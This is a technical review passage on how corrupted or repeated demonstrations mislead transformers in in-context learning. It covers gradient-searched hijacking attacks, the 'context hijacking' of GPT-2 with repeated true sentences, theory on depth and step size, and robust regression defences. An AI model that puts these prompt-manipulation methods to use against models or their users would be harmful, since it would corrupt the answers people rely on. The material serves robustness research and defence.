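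The gradient search requires the model's weights. An attacker without them could train a similar model, search for adversarial prompts on it, and use those prompts against the target, but this works only if the attack transfers. The approach looks promising against small transformers and much less so against larger ones, at least when the prompts are built on a single substitute model.

### Transformers and least squares diverge on corrupted prompts

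Anwar and colleagues use a different measure to compare transformers with least squares. They build a corrupted prompt by attacking either least squares or a transformer, give it to both, and calculate the mean squared distance between their predictions. If the transformer computed least squares, the distance would be zero whether or not the attack reached its target.

The distance was not zero, and it grew as α approached 1. Anwar and colleagues take this growth to mean that transformers and least squares agree less on prompts further from the training distribution. But the distance would grow somewhat even if the relative agreement stayed the same. Suppose an attack moves the least-squares prediction all the way to the target and always moves the transformer's prediction 80% as far. The mean squared distance between the predictions would be about 1.6α², which increases a hundredfold, from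 0.016 at α = 0.1 to 1.6 at α = 1. The existence of a difference is therefore more informative than its growth.

Feature attacks also transferred better from least squares to transformers than in the other direction. Some of the transformers made similar predictions to least squares on prompts designed to attack least squares, but the predictions were much further apart on prompts designed to attack a transformer. Anwar and colleagues infer that transformers probably have weaknesses of their own in addition to those of least squares. This fits the idea that the models approximate least squares imperfectly. An attack on least squares exploits a property of the method, which an approximation may share, while an attack on a transformer can exploit errors in the approximation.

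Different search settings may confound this comparison. The searches on least squares took ten times as many steps as the feature searches on transformers, at a learning rate a hundred times lower, so the two sets of prompts may differ in how extreme their corrupted values are. More extreme values would tend to produce more disagreement. For label attacks, the direction made no clear difference except with the 12-layer and 16-layer models, so the claim of extra weaknesses is supported mainly by the feature attacks.

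### Do trained transformers run a known algorithm?

Two main kinds of evidence support the claim that they do. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) reports that, on clean prompts, trained models closely match the predictions of gradient descent, exact least squares and ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalises large weights. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) proves by construction that a transformer with suitable weights can approximate ridge regression and least squares to any desired precision.

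Neither a construction nor agreement with least squares on clean prompts establishes what a trained model does with a corrupted prompt. A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may find different ones. Garg et al. note that least squares is the optimal estimator for these problems. Any sufficiently accurate model must therefore agree with it on clean prompts, so this agreement is weak evidence that the model uses a particular procedure.

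Later studies test the claim without an adversary. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, trained GPT-2-style models with the same dimension and prompt length as Anwar and colleagues, but drew all the training features from a 10-dimensional subspace of the 20-dimensional space. The models did well on new prompts from this subspace but badly on prompts from the 10 orthogonal directions, although least squares works equally well on both. When Hill and colleagues mixed the two kinds of features, the models also did not match least squares applied only to the part in the training subspace.

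These results rule out the possibility that the models run a general-purpose least-squares routine. They are weaker evidence of what the models do on familiar inputs, because training does not teach a model to handle directions absent from its training data, and those directions could interfere with a calculation that otherwise works.

Hill and colleagues also found that, on ordinary prompts with more demonstrations than unknowns, the transformer's error was several orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap, which extra depth did not close. Their deepest models, with up to 64 layers, reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸, while gradient descent run to convergence was almost a million times more precise. They also proved that one softmax attention head cannot multiply two numbers exactly for all inputs, as gradient descent requires.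 These results are evidence against transformers executing a standard algorithm exactly, but an error of 10⁻⁸ hardly matters for prediction, so they may still execute one approximately.

The training distribution also affects what the model learns. In *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks with non-Gaussian weights. When the weights were exponentially distributed, and so never negative, the transformer outperformed least squares and ridge regression on prompts of up to about 30 demonstrations. When the weights were distributed uniformly over a sphere, it closely tracked both methods. A fixed least-squares routine could not produce the first result, but a model that learns to predict well on its training tasks could produce both. Such a model would resemble least squares when least squares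 is close to the best available method.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes the findings of Hill and colleagues as consistent with memorising rather than running an algorithm. That seems too strong if it means that the models retrieve stored solutions, because they solve problems with weight vectors that were not in their training data. The evidence better fits a procedure that works on new tasks but depends on features of the training distribution.

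Anwar and colleagues conclude from the attacks only that there "could be qualitative differences" between what transformers do and the classical algorithms. They caution that their evidence is not mechanistic, since they observed predictions but did not trace the calculations that produced them. Hill and colleagues examined their models' activations and found that prompts from the training distribution produced final-layer activations concentrated along the same two directions, while unfamiliar prompts generally did not. This pattern is strongly correlated with low error, but it does not identify the algorithm. To identify it, researchers would have to find the intermediate quantities a proposed algorithm needs, such as a running estimate of w, and show that changing them inside the model changes its prediction as the algorithm requires.

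## How correct demonstrations near the decision boundary flip a classification

The attacks described so far put false or very unusual values into the prompt, but a language model can also go wrong when every sentence in its prompt is true. GPT-2 normally completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". Li and colleagues placed copies of the sentence "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" in front of it. The answer changed to "basketball" after 2 copies in the small version of GPT-2 (12 layers), 8 in the medium version (24 layers) and 11 in the large version (36 layers).

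Li and colleagues then ran the same test on 300 to 700 examples of each of four kinds of fact, namely a person's native language, citizenship or best sport, and the city of a landmark. They also added the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. On average, deeper versions needed more copies before their answers changed. The averages leave out examples where the answer still hadn't changed when the prompt reached its maximum length. If deeper models had more of these, which seems likely, the true difference is larger than the averages suggest. Some of the sentences are probably not literally true, since Nadal, for example, may be a decent basketball player, but none contradicts the right answer.

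### Words as clues to a stored fact

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues named this phenomenon context hijacking in *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024). After one statement that the Eiffel Tower is not in Chicago, GPT-2 and Gemma-2B placed the tower in Chicago. The larger LLaMA-7B did so only after eight copies of the statement. The instruction-tuned Gemma handled the word "not" somewhat better, but it failed when a second true sentence mentioned the Chicago river.

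They also tested this on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 factual prompts, each with a true and a false answer. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one. Putting "Do not think of Guam" before a question about the Eiffel Tower raised the success rate considerably, and each further copy, up to five, raised it again. True sentences of the form "The Eiffel Tower is not located in Guam" had a similar effect. Even a related word could have this effect, such as "France" when the false answer was "French".

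Jiang and colleagues explain this by comparing a language model to an associative memory, in which words in the prompt act as clues to a stored answer. In their simplified task, each token stands for a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and tokens that share many concepts with the answer appear more often in the prompt. They construct a one-layer transformer that solves this task. Its attention takes a plain average of the tokens, and its value matrix (which determines what each token contributes) links every token to the answers that differ from it in one concept. An answer's score is therefore the share of prompt tokens that differ from it in one concept. When they put the constructed value matrix into trained models, accuracy hardly fell.

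In such a memory, a sentence about Chicago adds clues for Chicago whether or not it contains "not", and repeating the sentence adds more. Jiang and colleagues call this a partial explanation. Their simplified task ignores word order, so it cannot represent a negation that reverses a sentence's meaning.

A simpler mechanism may explain part of the effect. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) finds that GPT-2 XL and several Llama models raise the probability of any token that has appeared in the prompt, even a randomly chosen one. This would make "basketball" more likely after any sentence that mentions it. It cannot fully explain why "France" promotes "French", since "French" never appears in the prompt.

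Li and colleagues derive how many copies a model of a given depth should withstand, which neither mechanism predicts. They replace the facts with a classification problem and the stored knowledge with a direction that all the training tasks share.

### Stored knowledge as a starting point

The label of a point x is again the sign of w·x, where w is a unit vector that varies from task to task around a common direction β. The memorised β corresponds to GPT-2's knowledge of Nadal's sport, and ordinary demonstrations let the transformer adjust from β to the current task's w.

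To build the attack, Li and colleagues write the query as

$$x_{\text{query}}=x_\perp+\sigma w$$

where $x_\perp$ is the query's projection onto the decision boundary and σ is its signed distance from the boundary. The prediction depends on a competition between the memorised direction, which usually favours the right label, and the N copies of $x_\perp$, which all carry the wrong one.

They prove that a linear transformer with L layers can reproduce L steps of gradient descent from any starting vector $v_0$, on the loss

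$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i (v\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$$

An extra embedding matrix before the first layer holds the starting vector $v_0$. It subtracts $v_0\cdot x_i$ from each label, so the label row of the prompt matrix contains the prediction errors of $v_0$. Every layer then updates these errors and the entry for the query.

The loss is a sum over demonstrations, so doubling the number of copies doubles the length of the gradient. The layer that Zhang and colleagues analysed divides by the length of the prompt, so any number of identical copies would have the same effect as one. The theory's conclusion that more copies do more damage therefore depends on leaving out this division.

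### Why the best steps become smaller

Li and colleagues next look for the starting vector and step size that minimise the error on ordinary training prompts. For standard Gaussian queries, the mean squared error of a vector v is

$$\Big\lVert v-\sqrt{2/\pi}\,w\Big\rVert^2+1-\frac{2}{\pi}$$

The best v therefore points along w and has a length of about 0.80. The remaining error of about 0.36 is unavoidable because a linear function cannot output only +1 and −1. Without demonstrations, w is unknown, and the best guess points along β. Li and colleagues show that the optimal starting vector is cβ, where c does not depend on the number of layers or the length of the training prompts. Their proof sets c to 0.80. The exact optimum should be slightly shorter, because the average of unit vectors pointing in different directions has a length below 1.

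For the step size α, they bound the avoidable error by a sum that behaves like

$$(1-\alpha n)^{2L}+\alpha dL$$

where n is the number of demonstrations in a training prompt and constants and logarithmic factors are left out. The first term is the part of the starting error that L steps fail to remove. The second comes from fitting chance patterns in a limited sample, and it grows with the total movement αL. Larger steps reduce the first term and increase the second. The two are about equal at

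$$\alpha=\frac{\log(n/d)}{2nL}$$

The step size falls with n because every extra demonstration makes the gradient larger. It falls with L because a deeper model can divide roughly the same total movement into more steps. Li and colleagues call this step size optimal, but it minimises an upper bound on the error, and a different step size could minimise the error itself.

A model's step size stays fixed after training. A model trained on long prompts takes small steps, so a few hijacking copies at test time have only a small effect.

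### Counting the copies

The effect of the copies has an exact formula. Call the prediction multiplied by the correct label the margin, so a positive margin means a correct classification, and let $m_0$ be the margin at the starting vector. If $v_0$ is perpendicular to $x_\perp$, the margin after L equal steps is

$$m=m_0-1+\big(1-\alpha N\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2\big)^L$$

With one layer, the margin simplifies to $m_0-\alpha N\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2$. Suppose the starting margin is 0.5, the squared length of $x_\perp$ is 20 and the step size is 0.005. Each copy then reduces the margin by 0.005 × 20 = 0.1, so N copies leave a margin of 0.5 − 0.1N. Five copies reduce it to zero, and a sixth makes it −0.1, which flips the classification.

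Six copies of $x_\perp$ are enough because they all point in the same direction. Ordinary demonstrations point in many directions, so $n$ of them contribute about $n$ to the sum of squared features along any one direction. Along the direction of $x_\perp$, $N$ copies contribute $N$ times its squared length, which is about $Nd$ for Gaussian features. Each copy therefore contributes about as much along that direction as $d$ ordinary demonstrations.

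Depth helps because each step depends on the remaining error. A single-layer model calculates its only step from the starting vector, so doubling the copies doubles the push, even if the result greatly overshoots the label. A deeper model takes a small step and recalculates the error. The next push is weaker because the model has already partly fitted the wrong label. The table below shows how much this helps in the example when the total movement stays the same.

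| Layers | Step size | Margin after 6 copies | Copies needed to flip | Copies needed if training prompts were twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | −0.10 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | −0.01 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 0.02 | 7 | 13 |
| 8 | 0.000625 | 0.04 | 7 | 14 |
| Unlimited | Approaching 0 | 0.05 | 7 | 14 |

The last column halves the step size and ignores the slight change in the logarithm. Doubling the training length almost doubles the number of copies the attack needs, while going from one layer to infinitely many adds only one copy in the original example. For GPT-2, the number of copies needed rose from 2 to 11 when the depth tripled. Smaller steps could contribute to that increase, but their effect in this example is far too small to explain it.

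Depth matters more for a query that starts with a margin above 1. At a starting margin of 1.5, a one-layer model still fails at the sixteenth copy, but a two-layer model never fails because the squared term in its formula cannot be negative. Few queries benefit from the second layer in this way. With a starting vector no longer than 0.80, a query must be almost 1.9 away from the boundary to have a margin of 1.5, and the attack matters mainly for queries close to the boundary.

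### What the theorem guarantees

Li and colleagues turn the formula into a statement about average error. If N is below about $n/d^{3/2}$, the copies barely change the error rate. If N lies between this value and about n/d, and σ has a uniform distribution, the error rate is at most

$$c_1-c_2\left(1-\frac{Nd}{nL}\right)^L$$

again up to constants and logarithmic factors next to Nd/(nL). The positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on how σ and w are distributed. The bound rises with the number of copies and falls with greater depth or longer training prompts. For d = 20 and n = 400, and with the hidden factors ignored, the copies begin to matter at about 5, and the theorem covers prompts of up to 20.

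The conclusion about depth is weaker than the one about training length. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error rate, and proving that shallow models do worse would require a lower bound. The possible benefit of depth is also small. If Nd/n is 0.5, the expression in brackets, raised to the power L, is 0.50 for one layer and at most 0.61 for any number of layers. A hidden logarithmic factor could easily be larger than this difference.

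The assumption of equal steps also favours depth. Li and colleagues prove that the order of the step sizes doesn't affect the result, and conclude that they can use one common size without losing generality. This doesn't follow, because unequal steps, in any order, may work better than equal steps of any size. *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) constructs linear transformers that run Chebyshev iteration, a method related to gradient descent that varies its step size. When the features are much more spread out in some directions than others, this method needs far fewer steps than equal-step gradient descent.

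If the total movement is fixed and no step overshoots, equal steps are the most robust against repeated copies. In the two-layer example, steps of 0.004 and 0.001 have the same total as two steps of 0.0025, but the margin after six copies is −0.04 instead of −0.01. A model that learned unequal steps to do well on clean prompts could therefore be easier to hijack than the theorem suggests. A model has little reason to vary its steps when training prompts are very long, because the features look almost equally spread in every direction, but it has more reason to when they are short.

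### Experiments on trained models

Li and colleagues first ran gradient descent without a transformer, in 15, 20 and 25 dimensions. For each number of steps from 1 to 8, they chose the step size that worked best on clean data. The best step size shrank as the number of steps or the training length grew, as the theory predicts. They then applied these settings to hijacking prompts with σ = 0.1, and accuracy was clearly better with more steps.

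They also trained linear transformers of different depths for 600,000 steps on 20-dimensional problems, with training prompts of 10, 20, 30 or 40 demonstrations. On clean prompts, the models were accurate after very few demonstrations and improved with more, which suggests that they had memorised the common direction and could adapt to the current task. On hijacking prompts, accuracy fell as the number of copies grew. Deeper models stayed more accurate, and accuracy fell more slowly in models trained on longer prompts.

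Another experiment varied the distance between the query and the boundary. As σ fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the models became much easier to hijack. According to the formula, this happens because a query closer to the boundary usually starts with a smaller margin, and each copy reduces the margin by about the same amount.

Models with the GPT-2 architecture, including softmax, followed the same trend with depth. This experiment is better evidence about depth than the comparison of the published GPT-2 models, because Li and colleagues' own models all had the same embedding size (256) and number of attention heads (8).

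None of these transformers met the conditions of the theorems, which require n to be at least of order d², or about 400 in 20 dimensions. The longest training prompts had a tenth of that. The experiments therefore show that the trends extend beyond the theory's range, but they do not test its formulas within it.

One result does not fit the one-step formula well. As the hijacking prompts grew longer, the linear transformers' accuracy levelled off at about 50%, which Li and colleagues interpret as random guessing. Every copy has the wrong label, so a model that followed the copies would have an accuracy of zero. The formula also predicts that accuracy tends to zero, because each additional copy lowers the margin. Deeper models might overshoot on such long prompts and sometimes end up on the correct side of the decision boundary again. The theorem excludes prompts of this length, so the result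 doesn't refute it, but the trained models probably don't process them in many small steps.

### From the boundary back to language models

The published GPT-2 models differ in width as well as depth. The smallest has 12 layers with 768 numbers per token, and the largest has 48 layers with 1,600. A larger model may have learned facts better, which in the theory would mean a larger starting margin. A model with twice the margin would withstand about twice as many copies even if it took the same steps. Li and colleagues' theory excludes this explanation by assuming that the starting vector does not depend on depth. Researchers could test the explanation by comparing how strongly each GPT-2 model prefers "tennis" to "basketball" before any misleading sentence appears.

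Evidence from newer models makes the explanation plausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examines prompts in which a passage contradicts something a model learned in training. When the prompt draws on both the passage and the model's memory, models follow the passage less often if the fact is well known. A Llama model followed it about 85% of the time for the facts it was least certain of, but 54% of the time for those it was most certain of. These passages were false, unlike the sentences in context hijacking, but the effect of prior certainty is what we would expect if memory and context compete.

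The two sides of this competition may be hard to separate inside a language model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier findings that some attention heads promote memorised answers and others promote answers from the prompt, but that heads can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly. Li and colleagues' model has no counterpart to this switching, since its memory is one fixed vector and each layer's steps have a fixed size.

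The classification problem also leaves out negation. Each copy in it is a correctly labelled point whose label differs from the query's. "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" does not give "basketball" as the answer to a similar question, so it resembles a misleading demonstration only if the model partly ignores the "not". Models still often do this. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models gave the same answer to a question and its negated form in 37–71% of cases, for example answering "Madrid" when asked which city is not the capital of Spain. This is a different failure from context hijacking, but it makes it less likely that context hijacking disappeared with GPT-2.

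Repetition may also have other effects in language. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025) told models not to mention a concept and then added distracting text. The concept became more accessible immediately after the instruction. Long or meaningful distractors strengthened this effect, but repetitive text helped the models suppress the concept. A theory in which the effects of copies add up would not predict this difference.

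The attack in the theorems is also easy to counter, because a filter that removes duplicates would leave one copy, which lowers the margin in the one-layer example only from 0.5 to 0.4. An adversary could respond with many different points close to $x_\perp$, which should have nearly the same effect, but the theorems do not cover such prompts. They also do not cover prompts that include ordinary demonstrations, where the attack might need considerably more copies.

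The whole argument depends on training producing a model that performs gradient descent with the best settings. Li and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for every depth, but not that training finds them. Zhang and colleagues proved that training does find them for one linear layer that starts from zero. This is less certain for deep models, particularly with softmax, since the hijacking attacks on GPT-2-style regression models already revealed behaviour that no single gradient step would produce. Depth may not always help either, as Gatmiry and colleagues prove that deeper linear transformers can be very sensitive to small distribution shifts in regression.

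## How vulnerability changes with depth, prompt length and the share of corrupted demonstrations

Anwar and colleagues found that adding layers did not consistently or meaningfully improve robustness to hijacking attacks in regression. They trained GPT-2-style models with 2 to 16 layers (1.7 to 12.7 million parameters), keeping the embedding size and number of attention heads fixed. They then attacked the models by gradient search, with targets unrelated to the correct answer (α = 1). By contrast, two 2024 studies they cite found that larger neural networks were naturally more robust.

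Depth may still have an effect despite this result. A feature attack on one demonstration already brings the targeted attack error close to zero, so the error cannot be used to tell whether the search needed more extreme values for deeper models. The smallest corruption that reaches the target would be a better measure.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

To study prompt length, Anwar and colleagues trained three 8-layer models for each length and tested them on prompts of that length. Longer prompts made both feature and label attacks less successful when the number of corrupted demonstrations was fixed, but length made almost no difference when the corrupted share was fixed.

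A possible explanation comes from the linear layer, where a demonstration of limited size in a prompt of M demonstrations has an influence proportional to 1/M. Corrupting k such demonstrations can therefore move the prediction by an amount proportional to k/M, the corrupted share. Doubling both k and M leaves this share unchanged.

The cancellation isn't exact when the model is retrained for each length. With standard Gaussian features, the trained layer multiplies its average by N/(N + d + 1), so training on longer prompts makes it give more weight to the demonstrations. One demonstration's influence is then proportional to 1/(N + d + 1). The table shows the largest shift in the prediction for d = 20 if each corrupted demonstration has a label of ordinary size and a feature vector of ordinary size that points along the query.

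| Demonstrations | Push from one | Push from four | Push from a tenth of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| 40 | 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 80 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 7.9 |

For the linear layer, a fixed share of corrupted demonstrations therefore becomes slightly more dangerous as prompts grow, and the push levels off at about 8.9. For least squares, the typical effect of corrupting a tenth of the labels by a fixed amount instead falls towards its limit, dropping by about a quarter between 40 and 160 demonstrations. We would expect a roughly flat result from a model that behaves like either method on long prompts.

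However, Anwar and colleagues did not limit the corrupted values, and without a limit an adversary can control a linear layer through one demonstration, however long the prompt. The argument explains their result only if something else limited each demonstration's influence. A GPT-2-style model's response may level off when a value becomes extreme, or the search may have stopped too early. On a linear layer, a search with a fixed share of corrupted demonstrations would need about twice as many steps at 160 demonstrations as at 40, so longer prompts would still look somewhat safer. This is a slight reason to favour the first explanation.

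The effect of a longer prompt depends on how the corrupted examples get in. If an attacker can insert three examples, adding more clean ones dilutes them. But if an attacker has corrupted a tenth of the database the examples come from, a longer prompt will contain more corrupted examples too.

The experiment also changes training and test prompt length together, since each longer test prompt is given to a model trained on longer prompts. The GPT-2-style models learn to predict after every demonstration, so a researcher could separate the two effects by training a model on 80-demonstration prompts and attacking its prediction after the first 40. Prompt length can matter even when every demonstration is clean and only the query is perturbed. Kumano proves that linear transformers of any fixed depth need on the order of √d demonstrations to come close to the robust Bayes error, whereas one is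 enough to come close to the best ordinary error.

### Why depth helped against context hijacking

Li and colleagues found that deeper models resist context hijacking better. Their experiments differ from those of Anwar and colleagues in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

| | Hijacking attacks (Anwar and colleagues) | Context hijacking (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted corruption | Any value in up to k demonstrations | Copies of a point on the decision boundary, labelled +1 or −1 |
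| Rest of the prompt | Clean demonstrations | Nothing except the query |
| Choice of attack | A search against each model's weights | The same recipe for every model |
| Task | Regression | Classification |
| Memorised prior | None, because the task vectors average to zero | A direction that all the tasks share |
| Models | GPT-2-style | Linear layers in the theory, linear and GPT-2-style in experiments |

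The architecture is an unlikely explanation, because Li and colleagues also saw the benefit of depth in the GPT-2-style models they trained on their classification problem.

The memorised prior matters more. In Li and colleagues' theory, depth helps a model stay close to a starting vector that usually classifies the query correctly. If the tasks had no common direction, the starting margin would be zero and a single misleading copy would make it negative at every depth, so depth would not help. In Anwar and colleagues' prompts, though, the clean demonstrations also favour the right answer, so the missing prior may not be the whole explanation.

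The freedom to choose any value could remove most of the remaining benefit. Suppose that the copies could carry a wrong label of size b instead of 1. In the notation of the previous section, the margin after L equal steps would be

$$m=m_0-b\left[1-\big(1-\alpha N\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2\big)^L\right]$$

In the earlier example, with a starting margin of 0.5, one copy flips a one-layer model if b is above 5. With unlimited depth and the same total movement, b has to be above about 5.25, so an adversary can cancel the benefit of depth by making the label 5% larger. The two-layer model with a starting margin of 1.5 never fails when b = 1, but it fails at the eleventh copy when b = 2.

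A gradient search makes this adjustment automatically for each model, whereas Li and colleagues' attack can vary only the number of copies. The disagreement therefore seems most likely to come from combining unlimited values with a search. The choice between regression and classification probably matters less, although it affects what the experiments can detect. Accuracy changes as soon as a prediction crosses zero, so it can reveal small differences between models on queries near the boundary.

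To test this, researchers could train GPT-2-style models of several depths on two sets of regression tasks, one with task vectors scattered around a common direction and one with task vectors that average to zero. They would then search for attacks under various limits on the corrupted values and record the smallest limit at which the prediction moves by a given amount. If depth raises that limit only for tasks with a common direction, the prior explains the disagreement. If depth raises it by a few percent in both sets, an attack without limits would hide a small benefit of depth. The models would need similar errors on clean prompts. Otherwise, a deeper model might look more robust only because it was more accurate.

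### A claimed law linking capacity and robustness

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, claim a general relation between a model's capacity and the distribution shift it can tolerate. Their adversary changes the distribution of tasks. They measure the change by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least distance, in a root-mean-square sense, that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For two Gaussian distributions of task vectors with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ in every direction, it satisfies

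$$W_2^2=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+d(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$$

A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every task distribution within distance ρ of a reference distribution. With d = 20 and ρ = 1, the adversary can move the average task vector by a distance of 1, or raise the standard deviation of every entry from 1 to about 1.22.

For a single layer of linear attention, Di Zhang and colleagues state that the error on the worst distribution in the ball is at most

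$$\mathcal{L}_0+C_1\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the error on the reference distribution, m is the capacity and N is the number of demonstrations. They conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows as √m, and that keeping the error constant requires extra demonstrations in proportion to ρ².

"Capacity" here means the dimension of an attention head, the length of the vectors it uses to compare tokens, not the number of layers or parameters. The preprint is inconsistent about this definition. In the theorem, m is the dimension of each head, but the description of the experiments divides m = 16 among four heads of dimension 4.

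Di Zhang and colleagues assume the claimed benefit of capacity. They attribute the factor √(d/m) to a lemma that bounds how much the prediction changes when the task vector changes, but that bound does not contain m. The factor appears only in the appendix, where they introduce it under "linear multi-head scaling assumptions" without deriving it. They report a machine-checked version of the proof, but a proof checker cannot establish that the assumptions are true of a trained transformer.

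Another lemma contradicts the claim by stating that the trained layer performs exact ridge regression, with a penalty λ that depends only on the noise and the spread of the training tasks. If so, models with different values of m would make identical predictions and be equally robust. The lemma is also wrong for a single linear layer. Di Zhang and colleagues cite Zhang, Frei and Bartlett for it, but the cited proof shows that such a layer takes one preconditioned gradient step, with a matrix that, unlike the one in ridge regression, does not adapt to the prompt.

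Ridge regression itself hardly needs protection from this adversary. The only part of its average squared error that depends on the task vector β is

$$\lambda^2\Big\lVert\Big(\sum_i x_ix_i^\top+\lambda I\Big)^{-1}\beta\Big\rVert^2$$

With d = 20, N = 40, λ = 0.1 (the preprint's value) and a standard Gaussian reference distribution, the worst shift of size 1 raises the error by less than 0.001. The bound's ρ²/√N term, with the stated constant of ½, allows an increase of about 0.08.

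The two scaling laws don't follow from the bound either. Increasing m shrinks only the √(d/m) term. With N = 40 and a tolerated increase of 0.1, the other term limits ρ to about 1.1 however large m is, so ρ cannot keep growing as √m. Keeping ρ²/√N constant requires N to grow as ρ⁴, and adding demonstrations does not reduce the √(d/m) term.

In synthetic experiments with m between 4 and 1,024, Di Zhang and colleagues found that the tolerable shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45. Increasing m could plausibly help when m is small, because heads with a combined dimension below d cannot compare features in every direction. Once they can, further width should make no difference to a single linear layer, so it is unclear why the reported growth continues.

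Even a correct version of the theorem would not cover a corrupted demonstration. After the adversary shifts the task distribution, one task vector still generates every label in the prompt and the correct answer to the query, so the demonstrations are accurate even if the task is unfamiliar. In a hijacking attack, the corrupted demonstrations contradict the others, and the correct answer is still that of the original task.

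### Do larger language models resist bad demonstrations better?

Di Zhang and colleagues corrupted demonstrations in a separate test of 21 language models with 0.1 to 7 billion parameters. They flipped the labels of up to half the demonstrations and measured the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%, averaged over three random seeds. They describe this as a qualitative stress test rather than a direct test of the theorem.

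On a task of separating safe from unsafe text, the results for the Qwen2.5-Instruct models did not rise steadily with size:

| Parameters | Layers | Tolerated share, 4 demonstrations | Tolerated share, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 3 billion | 36 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

Di Zhang and colleagues attribute the 3-billion-parameter model's advantage over the largest model to its extra layers. But a Cerebras-GPT model with 24 layers tolerated a 0.20 share of corrupted demonstrations, while a smaller one with 12 layers and the same head dimension tolerated 0.30.

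The measure is also hard to interpret. Some of the reported shares exceed one half, the stated limit of the test. A model that stays 70% accurate when most of the labels in its prompt are wrong is probably relying on what it learned about the task in earlier training rather than from the demonstrations. Across all 21 models, the tolerated share correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on clean prompts, so the test partly measures how well each model did before the attack.

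Tasks that a model cannot solve without demonstrations avoid much of this problem. In one such task, a model must work out which arithmetic operation a symbol represents. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted a single demonstration in this task and in a similar task with invented words. Across four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. The loss persisted in the larger models, and even when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct. It also depended on the corrupted demonstration's position, so the linear layer, where each demonstration has an equal influence of 1/M, is at best a rough guide to these models.

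Other studies disagree about whether size helps. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of demonstrations while keeping each one a correct example of the task. Accuracy fell most in smaller models and when a larger share of the demonstrations was altered. By contrast, *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) concludes that smaller models are more robust to noise because they concentrate on the most important hidden features, while larger models also cover less important features and are more easily distracted.

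These findings may be compatible, because a larger model could both recognise a task better from unusual but correct examples and learn more from false ones. Whether size helps would then depend on the kind of corruption, and the comparison of hijacking attacks with context hijacking suggests the same is true of depth.

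## How softmax attention, gating and robust regression limit an outlier's influence

Neither depth nor size reliably protects a model from corrupted demonstrations. Since the 1960s, statisticians have studied a version of this problem, which is how to fit a model when part of the data is false. Their work, known as robust statistics, establishes how much corruption a method can withstand and what it must compute to do so.

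### Contamination and the breakdown point

Contamination means that an adversary controls some fraction ε of the data. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018) contrast two versions in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*. In Huber's model, the adversary adds false points without seeing the true ones. In the stronger version, the adversary inspects the whole sample and replaces a fraction ε of it with any points it likes. A hijacking attack on k of M demonstrations is the stronger version with ε = k/M, except that the adversary also knows the query.

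The breakdown point of an estimator is the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far. For least squares it is 1/n, where n is the number of data points. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) gives the same value for least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of absolute errors instead of squared ones. It also gives the highest value that any regression-equivariant estimator can reach (one whose estimate shifts by v when v·x is added to every label):

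$$\frac{\lfloor (n-p)/2\rfloor+1}{n}$$

Here p is the number of unknown coefficients. Least trimmed squares looks for the subset of h points with the smallest squared error and ignores the rest. It reaches this value if h is chosen well.

For large n the limit is about one half, but for the prompts in the earlier sections, with 40 demonstrations and 20 unknowns, it is only 11/40, or 27.5%. An adversary can pick a false weight vector w′ that agrees with the true w on 19 clean demonstrations, because 19 equations leave one direction free in 20 dimensions. It then relabels 11 of the other demonstrations to match w′. Now w′ fits 30 demonstrations and w fits only 29, so the wrong vector fits the prompt better. A trained model might still reject a w′ of implausible length, because it also has information about which weight vectors are likely, but the breakdown point does not account for this.

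### Hard thresholding removes false labels

Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015), in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*, analyse a method for data in which only the labels are false. Their adversary sees all the features and correct labels, then changes up to a fraction α of the labels by any amount. The method works as follows:

1. Fit least squares to all the points.
2. Calculate each point's residual, the difference between its label and the fitted value.
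3. Keep the fraction 1 − β of the points with the smallest residuals, where β is at least α.
4. Refit to the points that remain, and repeat from step 2 until the fit is nearly exact.

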